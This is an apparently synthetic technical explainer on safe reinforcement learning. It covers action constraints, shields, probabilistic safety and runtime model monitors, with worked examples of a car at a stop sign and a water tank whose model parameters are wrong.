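# Safe reinforcement learning with action constraints when the environment model is wrong

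## Reinforcement learning with a restricted set of actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Programs have mastered Go this way, and engineers have applied the method to driving, manufacturing and finance. But a robot or a car can cause damage while it learns, and safe reinforcement learning aims to prevent this. A large family of safe methods checks each action against a model of the environment before the agent takes it, and blocks any action that cannot be shown to be safe under that model. This protection depends on the model's accuracy, and models of the physical world usually contain errors.

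### A car and a stop sign

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) uses a teaching example in which a car drives towards a stop sign and must not pass it. The example is simple enough to illustrate most of the definitions. The state consists of the car's position and speed. At short regular intervals, the controller chooses either full braking or acceleration, and the car moves according to the laws of physics until the next choice. The reward could be a small deduction for every second on the road, so that the total is higher when the car arrives earlier.

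Such a problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward function and a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. An action might have only one possible outcome on a dry road but several on a slippery one. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting slightly less.

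The agent does not know $T$, so it has to try actions to learn about the environment (exploration) as well as act on what it has learned (exploitation). A common way to combine the two is the ε-greedy rule, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise follows its current policy. This is harmless in a simulator, where a crashed car goes back to the start.

On a road, however, random exploration can be dangerous even when the policy is already excellent. Suppose the car's policy is to brake at the last possible moment, through 20 consecutive decisions, while ε is still 0.1. Half of the random choices are "accelerate", so each decision has a 5% chance of making the car accelerate instead of brake. The chance of at least one such mistake in the 20 decisions is 64%, and a single mistake takes the car past the sign.

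The problem does not reliably fade as the agent gets better at its task. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross a grid of slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. Without protection, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### Action constraints and shields

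An action constraint is a rule that gives, for each state, the set of actions the agent may take. For example, the car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if it could still stop before the sign after one more interval of acceleration. The car's equations of motion determine when this condition holds. A shield, which control engineers call a safety filter, enforces such a rule by removing or replacing disallowed actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) requires a shielded policy to pick only allowed actions and to depart from the original policy only where the original choice is disallowed. Like many other papers, it also uses "shield" for the rule itself.

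*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines and compares the three main ways to enforce a constraint. To illustrate the difference, suppose the car's pedal has a continuous range from −5 m/s² (full braking) to +3 m/s². In the current state, the constraint allows only −5 to −1, but the policy would choose +2 without it.

Masking takes the disallowed actions away before the policy chooses, so +2 is never on offer. With a finite list of actions this amounts to setting the probability of each disallowed action to zero and rescaling the rest:

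$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)},$$

where $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 for an allowed action and 0 otherwise. Replacement lets the policy choose and then swaps a disallowed choice for an allowed one, either a random draw from the allowed range or a fixed safe action such as −5. Projection swaps it for the nearest allowed action, here −1. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield that masks a pre-shield and one that overwrites the agent's choice a post-shield. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask; a post-shield works with any algorithm but can blur the link between an action and its reward.

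If the constraint is correct, all three methods keep the agent equally safe, but they differ in how well the agent learns. Krasowski and colleagues tested them on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each. No shielded agent violated the specification, and replacement earned the most reward on average. Projection caused problems in practice because small numerical errors could leave the optimiser with no solution. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that two small control tasks are weak evidence for a general ranking.

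Projection has another side effect, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call action aliasing. In the example above, +2, +1 and 0 all become −1 and earn the same reward, so the learner cannot tell from the reward that 0 was the better attempt. The usual remedy is to reduce the reward in proportion to the size of the correction. Krasowski and colleagues also found that deducting reward for each intervention raised performance. But when Fulton and colleagues penalised blocked actions in an agent that learned from images, its performance fell and the penalty did not steer it away from unsafe states. Whether to combine a shield with a penalty seems to depend on the task.

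### Penalties and cost limits

A penalty can also stand alone, with no shield behind it. The designer subtracts a large amount of reward whenever the car passes the sign and hopes that the agent learns to stop. A more careful version keeps safety apart from reward. In a constrained MDP, one of the most popular formulations according to the survey by Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, each step carries a cost $c$ as well as a reward $r$, and the agent solves

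$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le \xi .$$

Here $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected totals of reward and cost under policy $\pi$, and $\xi$ is the limit. If reward and cost have the same discount, the value of the combined signal $r+\lambda c$ is $V_r^\pi+\lambda V_c^\pi$, so an algorithm can treat the limit as a penalty whose weight $\lambda$ it adjusts during training.

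Both methods shape the policy without blocking any particular action. If running the sign has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per drive, a policy that runs the sign on one drive in a hundred satisfies the constraint. During training the agent may exceed the limit, because it has to run the sign several times to learn the cost. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, add that a cost limit does not stop an agent from repeating the same catastrophic mistake unless the limit is so tight that the agent prefers not to move at all.

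*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with suitably chosen costs and no discounting, a limit on expected cost implies a limit on the probability of harm. The converse is false. For example, a car that enters a forbidden area on 1% of its drives, and stays there for five steps each time, meets a 1% limit on the probability of harm. But it averages 0.05 forbidden steps per drive, which exceeds an expected-cost limit of 0.01.

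Penalties and cost limits have the advantage of needing no model. The agent learns from experience what to avoid, which may be enough where mistakes do little harm. An action constraint can prevent mistakes from the start, but someone has to know enough about the environment to specify it.

### Unharmed and already unable to stop

Forbidding only the actions that cause immediate harm does not keep the car safe. At 20 m/s with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the car needs $v^2/2b = 400/10 = 40$ metres to stop. If it is doing 20 m/s at 30 metres from the sign, it has not yet hit anything or broken a rule, but it will pass the sign at 10 m/s or more whatever the controller does. A shield that intervenes only when the next action would carry the car past the sign is too late, because no available action can then stop the car in time.

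Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$ in which every available action leads to the next state and $s_n$ is the crash. The mistake was the action that led into $s_1$, rather than the last transition, because no later action could prevent the crash. Könighofer and colleagues call such states dangerous. In their example of a delivery drone among buildings, an unfavourable wind can force a collision from cells up to three moves away.

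An action is safe if every state it can lead to is free of harm and offers at least one safe action. If the car starts in a harm-free state that offers a safe action, and takes only safe actions, it will always have another one available.

The simplest way to meet the requirement is to choose in advance a fallback action that is known, under the assumed model, always to keep the system safe. For the car it is full braking, and for a drone it might be landing. The fallback shows that a safe continuation exists and gives the shield something to execute when the policy's choice fails the test. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term realizability for the general property that the shield can produce a safe action in every state of the environment.

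Sometimes no action is perfectly safe. If wind gusts have no upper limit, for example, any move a drone makes carries some risk, so the safety specification (the formal statement of what must never happen) has to allow a small probability of harm. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a 5% chance that wind would displace the drone at each move and a horizon of 20 moves. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone take the long way round a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk let it fly through the gap, and agents with those shields learned faster and collected more reward than agents with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

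However, an agent can now reach a state where every action's risk exceeds the threshold. The shield of Pranger and Könighofer then permits only the least risky actions, which limits the risk but no longer keeps it below the threshold.

### How the model can be wrong

Everything so far has relied on an assumed model, the description of how the environment responds to actions. Even the fallback relies on it, since full braking is safe only if the brakes work as the designer thinks. The model can be crude, because Krasowski and colleagues require only that it cover everything safety-relevant that the real system can do. A model that underestimates the brakes meets this requirement. If the real brakes deliver 6 m/s² but the model assumes 5, the shield forbids some harmless acceleration and the car arrives later. If the model overestimates the brakes, the shield can allow dangerous actions. Model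 mismatch, a difference between model and environment that can change which actions are safe, comes in several kinds.

- A wrong parameter. The model has brakes of 5 m/s² and the real ones deliver 4. The stopping distance from 20 m/s is then 50 metres instead of 40, and a car that brakes where the shield first insists on it can cross the line at almost 9 m/s.
- A missing effect. The real brakes respond half a second late, and the model has no delay in it at all. This also adds 10 metres at 20 m/s, so a weaker braking value of 4 would seem to repair the model. At 10 m/s, however, the repaired model gives 12.5 metres and the real car needs 15. No single value of the parameter fits every speed, because the equation has the wrong form. Other road users belong here too, if they do things the designer never listed.
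- A wrong probability. Every outcome in the model is possible and none is absent, but the odds are off. If the brakes slip once in a hundred applications and the model has once in a thousand, an action can look acceptable under a limit of one in two hundred and in truth exceed it. Brorholt and colleagues study this case: they know which transitions can occur and have to estimate how often.
- A hidden parameter that changes between episodes. The car carries a different load on each trip, and no sensor reports the weight. A value that was right yesterday is wrong today, so data from earlier trips can mislead.
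- A wrong reading of the state. The equations of motion are perfect, but the camera places the sign five metres further away than it is. The shield then applies the right rule to the wrong state. Fulton and colleagues point out that the sign's position is not an input to a real car at all, since software has to extract it from images. A known bound on the error helps, because the designer can subtract it from the distance; an unnoticed sign has no such bound.

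Anyone who builds a shield for such a car has to decide which model to assume and how to derive the set of allowed actions from it. They also have to decide how to revise this constraint once observations contradict the model. The car first needs a way to detect the contradiction, such as a monitor that compares each movement with the predicted one.

But revision requires data, which the agent gathers by acting. Brorholt and colleagues reject collecting experience first and computing the shield afterwards, because nothing protects the agent during collection. The third question is therefore whether to verify safety during exploration, when the model is least accurate, or only once the trained policy is in use.

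## How an assumed model decides which actions are allowed

The car approaching the stop sign is always allowed to brake, so the action constraint only has to specify when the car is allowed to accelerate. This condition follows from the equations of motion in a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving the stop-sign rule

The car is at position $x$ with speed $v$, and the sign is at position $m$. Full acceleration is $A$, full braking is $b$, and the controller chooses again at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. In *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) derive the rule by working backwards from the point where the car stops.

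Since the stopping distance is $v^2/2b$, the car can still stop in time if

$$v^2\le 2b(m-x).$$

If the controller could react at any instant, this condition would be enough. The car could accelerate until the two sides were equal and then brake. Quesel and colleagues prove that version safe too, but they note that it would need sensors that measure position and speed continuously. A real controller has to live with its choice until the next interval. If the car accelerates now, it must still be able to stop up to $\varepsilon$ seconds later, when it has travelled another $v\varepsilon+\tfrac12A\varepsilon^2$ metres and its speed has risen to $v+A\varepsilon$. With these values the condition becomes

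$$(v+A\varepsilon)^2\le 2b\left(m-x-v\varepsilon-\tfrac12A\varepsilon^2\right).$$

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain $\varepsilon$ on one side gives the stop-sign rule. The car may accelerate only if

$$2b(m-x)\ge v^2+(A+b)(A\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon v).$$

The $v^2$ on the right accounts for braking from the current speed. The remaining terms account for one interval of acceleration, and they grow with speed. Quesel and colleagues warn against replacing those remaining terms with a fixed safety margin, because no fixed distance is enough for every speed and every car.

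For a car travelling at 10 m/s with $A=2$, $b=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the right-hand side is $100+8\times10.5=184$, and dividing by $2b=12$ gives a minimum distance of 15.33 metres. Adding up the distances directly gives the same result, since the car covers 5.25 metres in half a second of acceleration, reaches 11 m/s, and then needs $121/12=10.08$ metres to stop. The shield therefore allows the car to accelerate or brake at 15.4 metres from the sign, but only to brake at 15.3 metres.

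The same derivation works for a pedal with a continuous range, with the chosen acceleration $u$ in place of $A$. At 14 metres, full acceleration fails the test, but any acceleration up to about 0.68 m/s² passes. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of this kind for a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. Quesel and colleagues use a coarser test, which allows the whole range if full acceleration passes and otherwise requires full braking. Their car has to brake at 14 metres even though it could safely hold its speed. Both rules are provably safe, so a safety proof alone doesn't show that a rule blocks only unsafe actions.

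### What the proof establishes

The derivation looked at a single interval, but a drive consists of many, with braking and acceleration in any order. Fulton and colleagues state the safety of the whole drive in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for systems in which software decides in steps while physical quantities change continuously. The description of the system is a hybrid program, which is like an ordinary program except that its instructions include differential equations. With the loop split into two named parts, the formula is

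$$v^2\le 2b(m-x)\wedge v\ge0\wedge A\ge0\wedge b>0\;\rightarrow\;[(\mathit{ctrl};\,\mathit{plant})^*]\;x\le m$$

$$\mathit{ctrl}:\quad a:=-b\;\;\cup\;\;?\big(2b(m-x)\ge v^2+(A+b)(A\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon v)\big);\;a:=A$$

$$\mathit{plant}:\quad t:=0;\;\{x'=v,\;v'=a,\;t'=1\;\&\;v\ge0\wedge t\le\varepsilon\}$$

In *ctrl*, the symbol ∪ means the controller can freely choose between braking and, if the condition after the question mark holds, accelerating. In *plant*, the control engineering term for the physical system, the car moves with the chosen acceleration for any time up to $\varepsilon$ and never rolls backwards. The star repeats the loop any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So if the car starts out able to stop before the sign, no sequence of allowed choices takes it past the sign.

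This formula doesn't include a policy, so the result holds for any neural network, trained or untrained, provided that a shield enforces the test. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer showed how to turn such a proven controller into a filter on a learning agent's actions. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on this construction.

The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, survives every allowed pass through the loop and implies safety. Here it is the stopping condition $v^2\le2b(m-x)$, together with $v\ge0$. It holds at the start because the formula assumes it. It implies $x\le m$ because $v^2$ cannot be negative and $b$ is positive. While the car brakes, $v^2$ and $2b(m-x)$ both fall at the rate $2bv$, so the inequality stays true. After $t$ seconds of acceleration, the inequality amounts to

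$$v^2+(A+b)(At^2+2vt)\le2b(m-x),$$

where $v$ and $x$ are the values at the start of the interval. The left side is largest at $t=\varepsilon$, and there it is the stop-sign rule. So the rule is the test that keeps the invariant true through one interval of acceleration.

A theorem prover can check all these steps. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes one called KeYmaera X, which engineers have used to verify ground robots, railway systems and an aircraft collision avoidance system. A logical mistake in a finished proof is unlikely, because the prover's results depend on a core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code and researchers have verified its logic in two other proof assistants.

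But the theorem applies only to the hybrid program. Platzer illustrates this with a file that contains a correct safety proof for a bouncing ball. If someone renames the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and reruns the proof, it still succeeds, but this doesn't make any car safer. The model is also wrong for real balls, because it assumes that they lose no speed when they bounce.

### A valid proof with a false premise

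Suppose the car's brakes deliver only 4 m/s², but the designer entered $b=6$. At 15.33 metres from the line and 10 m/s, the shield lets the car accelerate. Half a second later the car is doing 11 m/s with 10.08 metres left, and the shield allows only full braking. The car needs $121/8=15.13$ metres to stop, so it crosses the line at more than 6 m/s and stops about 5 metres past it. With the correct value, $b=4$, the shield would have let the car accelerate only if it was at least 20.4 metres from the line.

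The proof is still valid, but it shows that a car with brakes of strength $b$ stays behind the line, and this car's brakes do not have strength $b=6$. Fulton and colleagues likewise note that if the equations do not capture how the car behaves, the test for acceleration is wrong.

The minimum distance also depends on the control interval and the engine's acceleration. If a busy processor stretches the control interval from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, the distance rises from 15.3 to 18.3 metres. If the engine delivers 3 m/s² instead of 2, the distance rises from 15.3 to 16.4 metres. The effect of a braking error grows quickly with speed. At 20 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² instead of 6 adds more than 18 metres to the minimum distance.

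A model can also have an error that does not show up in its parameters. Quesel and colleagues give the example of a cruise control that must keep a car at or below a set speed. Their first model lets the car's motion continue only while its speed is within that limit. The prover accepts the controller, but it also accepts a faulty one that always accelerates, because time in this model cannot pass once the car is about to exceed the limit. When the model allows speeds above the limit, the proof for the faulty controller correctly fails. An impossible test has a similar effect. If the program requires a square to be negative, no run gets past that test, so every safety claim about what follows is trivially true.

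The usual precaution is to assume the worst plausible value. In another of the tutorial's examples, the designer knows only that full braking lies between two bounds, and the rule uses the lower one. With a lower bound of 4 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s may accelerate only if it is at least 20.4 metres from the sign. This limit is right for a car that can brake at only 4 m/s², but it prevents a car that can brake at 6 m/s² from accelerating over about 5 metres of road where it could have done so safely.

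### A game against the environment

Many environments have no convenient equations of motion, but a designer can describe them with a finite list of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats safety in such an environment as a game. In each round, the environment picks an observation, then the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if the game never leaves the safe states.

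One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Up to 1 litre flows out per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. This description is an abstraction of the real tank. It contains no probabilities and leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which is what the agent has to learn.

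A computer solves the game by starting with all safe states and removing every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent no action leading to a remaining state. Each removal can make other states fail the same test, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions that lead to a state inside it. In the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would bring the level to 100, and by then it would be too late to close the valve.

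The winning region plays the same role as the invariant in the car example. The agent starts inside it, every allowed action keeps the agent there, and every state in it is safe. Control engineers often define such a set with a barrier function, whose sign shows whether a state is in the set. For the car, a person or the prover had to find the right formula, whereas the elimination procedure always finds the largest possible set. The shield is therefore what *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a maximally permissive winning strategy. Alshiekh and colleagues similarly prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

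Suppose, however, that the real pipe delivers up to 3 litres per second. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the 100-litre tank could have to hold 102 litres. The correct limit was 90 litres. An abstraction that allows too many possibilities makes the shield too strict. If the real inflow never exceeds 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 95 litres is harmless, but the shield forbids it.

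Once the tank's observed behaviour departs from the abstraction, this shield offers no further protection. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work in environments that match its model. In their tank example, they merge all such cases into a single "paradise state", from which the agent can no longer lose. If the volume rose by 3 litres in one second, the game would enter this state and the shield would allow every action from then on, so any further constraint would have to come from another component.

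The method also needs more computation as environments grow. The tank alone produces a game with 602 states, and the work of analysing every state-action pair in advance grows exponentially with the number of features. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) avoid much of this work by analysing only the decisions the agent is about to face. They also report that the coarse abstractions often used to reduce computation can make a shield too restrictive.

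### Allowing a small probability of harm

A shield computed from a game against the environment treats an outcome with a probability of one in a million the same as one with a probability of one half, so it may block nearly every action where some risk is unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore computes how likely each action is to lead to harm, using only the part of the MDP that matters for safety. In its experiments with Pac-Man and service robots, shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

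Brorholt and colleagues define their version with three numbers: a horizon $h$, a risk limit $\theta$ and a tolerance $\kappa$. Let $P_h(s)$ be the best achievable probability of staying safe for $h$ steps from state $s$. It is 0 if $s$ is itself unsafe, and $P_0(s)=1$ for every safe state. For an action $a$ in a safe state,

$$P_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,P_{h-1}(s'),\qquad P_h(s)=\max_a P_h(s,a).$$

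The shield allows every action with $P_h(s,a)\ge1-\theta$. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose $P_h(s,a)$ is within $\kappa$ of the highest value available. With $\kappa=0$, this gives the least-risk rule of Pranger and Könighofer.

For a small example, let a car drive along an icy road. It is in its lane, on the verge or in the ditch, and it can go slow or fast. The assumed model has these probabilities:

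| State | Action | To lane | To verge | To ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | slow | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane | fast | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Verge | slow | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Verge | fast | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the ditch is unsafe, and a car in the ditch stays there. Let $h=20$, $\theta=0.05$ and $\kappa=0.1$. From the lane, the best achievable probability of staying safe is 1, because the car can keep going slowly. From the verge it is 0.8, because the slow action returns the car to its lane four times out of five. Going fast in the lane therefore has a value of $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.8=0.96$, which is above 0.95, so the shield allows it. On the verge neither action reaches 0.95, so the κ rule applies. It allows any action with a value of at least $0.8-0.1=0.7$, which leaves only "slow".

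Suppose the true probability of sliding from the lane to the verge at high speed is 0.3, but the model assumes 0.2. The true value of going fast is $0.7+0.3\times0.8=0.94$, so the shield should block it, but a shield computed from the assumed model allows it. A designer could make this error by estimating the probability from 50 trials. With a true value of 0.3, about 8% of such experiments would produce 10 slides or fewer, giving an estimate of 0.2 or lower. The opposite error, assuming 0.3 when the true probability is 0.2, would make the shield block an action that meets the limit. An interval MDP, which gives each probability a lower and an upper bound, can represent this uncertainty.

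A designer can also discard the probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer's tool can replace chance with an adversary that always picks the worst outcome. On the icy road, the adversary would push a fast car onto the verge and then into the ditch, so the shield would allow only "slow" in the lane. This shield is the same whether the true probability is 0.2 or 0.3, but it never lets the driver go fast. It also fails if a slow car can slide, because the model contains no such transition.

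### Limits that remain when the model is right

Probabilistic shields have two weaknesses even when their probabilities are correct. One is a horizon that is too short. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues warn that an agent can reach a state where every action is dangerous if the shield does not look far enough ahead. For example, suppose the stop-sign car is travelling at 10 m/s, 11 metres from the sign, and the model has the correct braking rate of 6 m/s². Accelerating for half a second and then braking for half a second covers 10 metres, so a shield with a horizon of two intervals finds no violation and allows the car to accelerate. But accelerating for half a second and then braking to a stop takes 15.33 metres.

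Small risks also add up. The value of 0.96 for going fast assumes that the car drives as carefully as possible afterwards, and the shield repeats this assumption at every step. A driver who always goes fast in the lane and slow on the verge never takes a forbidden action. Yet even if all the assumed probabilities are correct, this driver has a 49% probability of ending up in the ditch within 20 moves, almost ten times $\theta$.

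*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that a shield cannot always both guarantee a limit on the probability of harm and leave alone every policy that meets the limit. In the paper's example, the limit is 50%, and chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and one that certainly ends in harm. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the states meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to cause harm. The shield observes only the state the agent reaches, not what the policy would have done in the other. To guarantee the limit for every policy, it must therefore block the harmful action in at least one state, which interferes with a policy that takes the harmful action only in that state and so was within the limit.

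Shields that take the agent's history into account can guarantee that the limit holds for the whole run. Heck and colleagues build such shields from recorded histories and actions. Their shields are safe under the model from the start and become less restrictive as the records grow, but they can need very large records. On the icy road, a driver who goes fast twice and slowly from then on already has a risk of 7.8%, so a shield with a 5% limit for the whole drive has to restrict how often the driver goes fast. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also offers a strict guarantee if the safety-relevant transition probabilities are known.

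### Allowing unsafe actions and blocking safe ones

Each construction uses different information from the model, and errors in that information can make the constraint too loose or too tight. All of them also need a correct reading of the current state.

| Construction | Taken from the model | Allows unsafe actions when | Blocks safe actions when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign rule | Equations of motion, $b$, $A$, $\varepsilon$ | Real brakes are weaker, the engine stronger or the intervals longer | Real brakes are stronger, the engine weaker or the intervals shorter |
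| Game-based shield | The possible outcomes of each action | A real outcome is missing | The model contains outcomes that never occur |
| Probabilistic shield | Possible outcomes and their probabilities | The model understates the risk of an action | The model overstates that risk |

A single wrong equation can make the constraint too loose at one speed and too tight at another for the same car. For example, the car above brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay, but the model assumes 4 m/s² and no delay. At 10 m/s, the model gives a stopping distance of 12.5 metres when the car needs 15, so the constraint is too loose. At 30 m/s, the model gives 112.5 metres when the car needs 105, so the constraint is too tight.

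A designer who is unsure of the model can err on the side of caution by assuming weaker brakes or adding possible outcomes. Feng and colleagues observe that such a conservative model may make the agent overly cautious. A shield that blocks an action also prevents the agent from finding out what the action does. On the icy road, if the shield never allows the car to go fast in its lane, the agent gets no data on how often a fast car slides.

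An overly loose constraint may go unnoticed for a long time. The car that can brake at only 4 m/s² never violates the rule computed for 6 m/s², and it always stops in time if its policy brakes early. The error becomes visible when the car brakes hard. In the example above, the car starts braking at 11 m/s, and half a second later it has slowed by 2 m/s instead of the predicted 3. It then needs 10.1 metres to stop but has only 5.1 left.

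## Detecting a wrong model while the agent runs, and the immediate response

When the car slowed by 2 m/s instead of the predicted 3, its own sensor readings were enough to show that the model was wrong. The controller already reads position and speed at every decision, so it only has to compare them with the model's predictions. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to turn a verified model into tests that make this comparison while the system runs.

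### Testing actions and testing transitions

A controller monitor tests a proposed action before it takes effect. The action passes if the verified controller could have chosen it in the current state. Otherwise, a verified fallback action replaces it. For the stop-sign car, the shield already applies this test.

A model monitor tests a transition after it has happened and returns true if some run of the model leads from the earlier state to the later one. Only this monitor can detect weak brakes, because the controller monitor relies on the assumed braking value.

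Mitsch and Platzer considered two simpler tests and rejected both. The first checks the safety specification, $x\le m$, which fails only after the car has passed the sign. The second checks the invariant, $v^2\le2b(m-x)$, but once the invariant is false, the proof no longer covers anything the controller does next, including the fallback. Comparing transitions with the model can give an earlier warning, because a transition can depart from the model while the invariant still holds.

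In differential dynamic logic, angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run". If $z$ stands for all the variables before the transition and $z^+$ for their observed values afterwards, the model monitor has to decide whether

$$\langle(\mathit{ctrl};\,\mathit{plant})^*\rangle\; z=z^+ .$$

This formula contains a loop and differential equations, so it is hard to evaluate quickly on board. A theorem prover therefore simplifies it in advance. It reduces the loop to a single pass and solves the equations, which leaves only arithmetic on measured numbers. It also proves that the arithmetic implies the original formula. The fastest version of the tool generated controller monitors for a water tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed limiter in less than half a minute each. The largest monitor contained 163 operators.

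If the first state meets the model's starting condition and the model monitor has returned true for every transition, then every observed state is safe. This theorem covers the drive only up to the latest measurement, because the next transition may not fit the model.

### The stop-sign car under a model monitor

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, give the model monitor for a car on a straight line that can accelerate or coast. With braking in place of coasting, and with the stop-sign rule added, the monitor is

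$$0\le t^+\le\varepsilon\;\wedge\;v^+\ge0\;\wedge\;v^+=v+a^+t^+\;\wedge\;x^+=x+vt^++\tfrac12a^+(t^+)^2$$

$$\wedge\;\Big(a^+=-b\;\vee\;\big(a^+=A\,\wedge\,2b(m-x)\ge v^2+(A+b)(A\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon v)\big)\Big).$$

The first line checks that the interval was short enough and that speed and position changed as the equations of motion require. The second checks that the car either braked or was allowed to accelerate.

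As before, the model has $A=2$, $b=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, but the real brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The car is travelling at 10 m/s, 15.4 metres from the sign, and accelerates for half a second. The sensors then show that it has travelled 5.25 metres and reached 11 m/s. Both values match the equations of motion, and the stop-sign rule allows acceleration at 15.4 metres, so the monitor returns true.

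Now 10.15 metres remain and the shield allows only braking. The model predicts a speed of 8 m/s after another half second, with a further 4.75 metres travelled. The sensors then measure 9 m/s and 5 metres, so the monitor returns false.

The alarm is correct but comes too late, because the car could no longer stop in time when it began to brake. The earlier acceleration matched the model, which was right about the engine. A transition is evidence only about the parts of the model that it involves, so the monitor could not test the braking value until the car braked. If the car had braked briefly 100 metres earlier, the alarm would have come while there was still ample room to stop.

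### After the fact

A shield can block a bad action before it is executed, but it cannot undo a transition that has already happened. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves a recovery theorem for each case. If an action fails the controller monitor's check, the fallback preserves the invariant, provided that the physical model is right. If a transition fails the model monitor's check, the fallback would have preserved the invariant had it started at the beginning of the interval in which the deviation occurred. However, the monitor detects the deviation only at the end of that interval.

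How much this matters depends on the size of the deviation. In the water-tank simulation from the 2016 paper, the controller runs every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds it chooses too much inflow, and the controller monitor stops it before the water level changes. Between 12 and 14 seconds a small unexpected inflow enters the tank. The controller monitor misses it, but the model monitor detects it at 14 seconds. Draining the tank then keeps the level safe, but only because the disturbance was small.

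A prediction monitor is designed to allow for such unexpected motion. The designer states a bound on how far the real motion can depart from the model, and the monitor blocks any action that could break the invariant within the next interval if the motion departs by that much. Without this bound, no method can guarantee safety, because the real system could do anything between two measurements.

Suppose the designer of the stop-sign car allows for a deviation of 2 m/s² in either direction. In the worst case, the car then accelerates at 4 m/s² for half a second, covers 5.5 metres and reaches 12 m/s. From there the invariant requires $144/12=12$ metres, so the minimum distance for accelerating at 10 m/s rises from 15.3 to 17.5 metres. The car with weak brakes needs 20.4 metres. The prediction monitor's minimum distance is too short because it allows for a deviation only during the next interval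 and assumes full-strength brakes after that, so a permanent fault has to be included in the model itself.

### Noise, false alarms and slow drift

The monitor for the stop-sign car contains equations, and real sensor readings never satisfy them exactly. A speed reading of 10.98 m/s instead of 11 makes the monitor return false although nothing is wrong. Mitsch and Platzer expect monitors built from exact models to trigger the fallback rather often, so they add the expected errors to the model before proving it safe. In the water tank model, the measured level may differ from the true level by a stated amount, the flow may vary and the clock may run slow. The proof then covers these errors, and only larger ones raise an alarm.

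*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018), a tool that compiles verified models into programs that run on real robots, loosens the test in another way. One robot drives along a corridor at speed $v$ and must not hit an obstacle at distance $d$. The exact test would be $d^+=d-vt^+$. VeriPhy instead uses $d^+\ge v(\varepsilon-t^+)$, which requires only that the robot have enough room for the rest of the interval. This is enough for the safety proof, and ordinary sensor noise far from an obstacle no longer makes the test fail.

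The looser test also discards evidence. Suppose the robot's commanded speed is 1 m/s, the control interval is 0.5 seconds, and the distance to the wall drops from 5 metres to 1 metre in 0.2 seconds. Something is badly wrong, but the test still passes because it requires only 0.3 metres. A designer who wants to detect model errors while they are still harmless would need to keep a stricter test as well.

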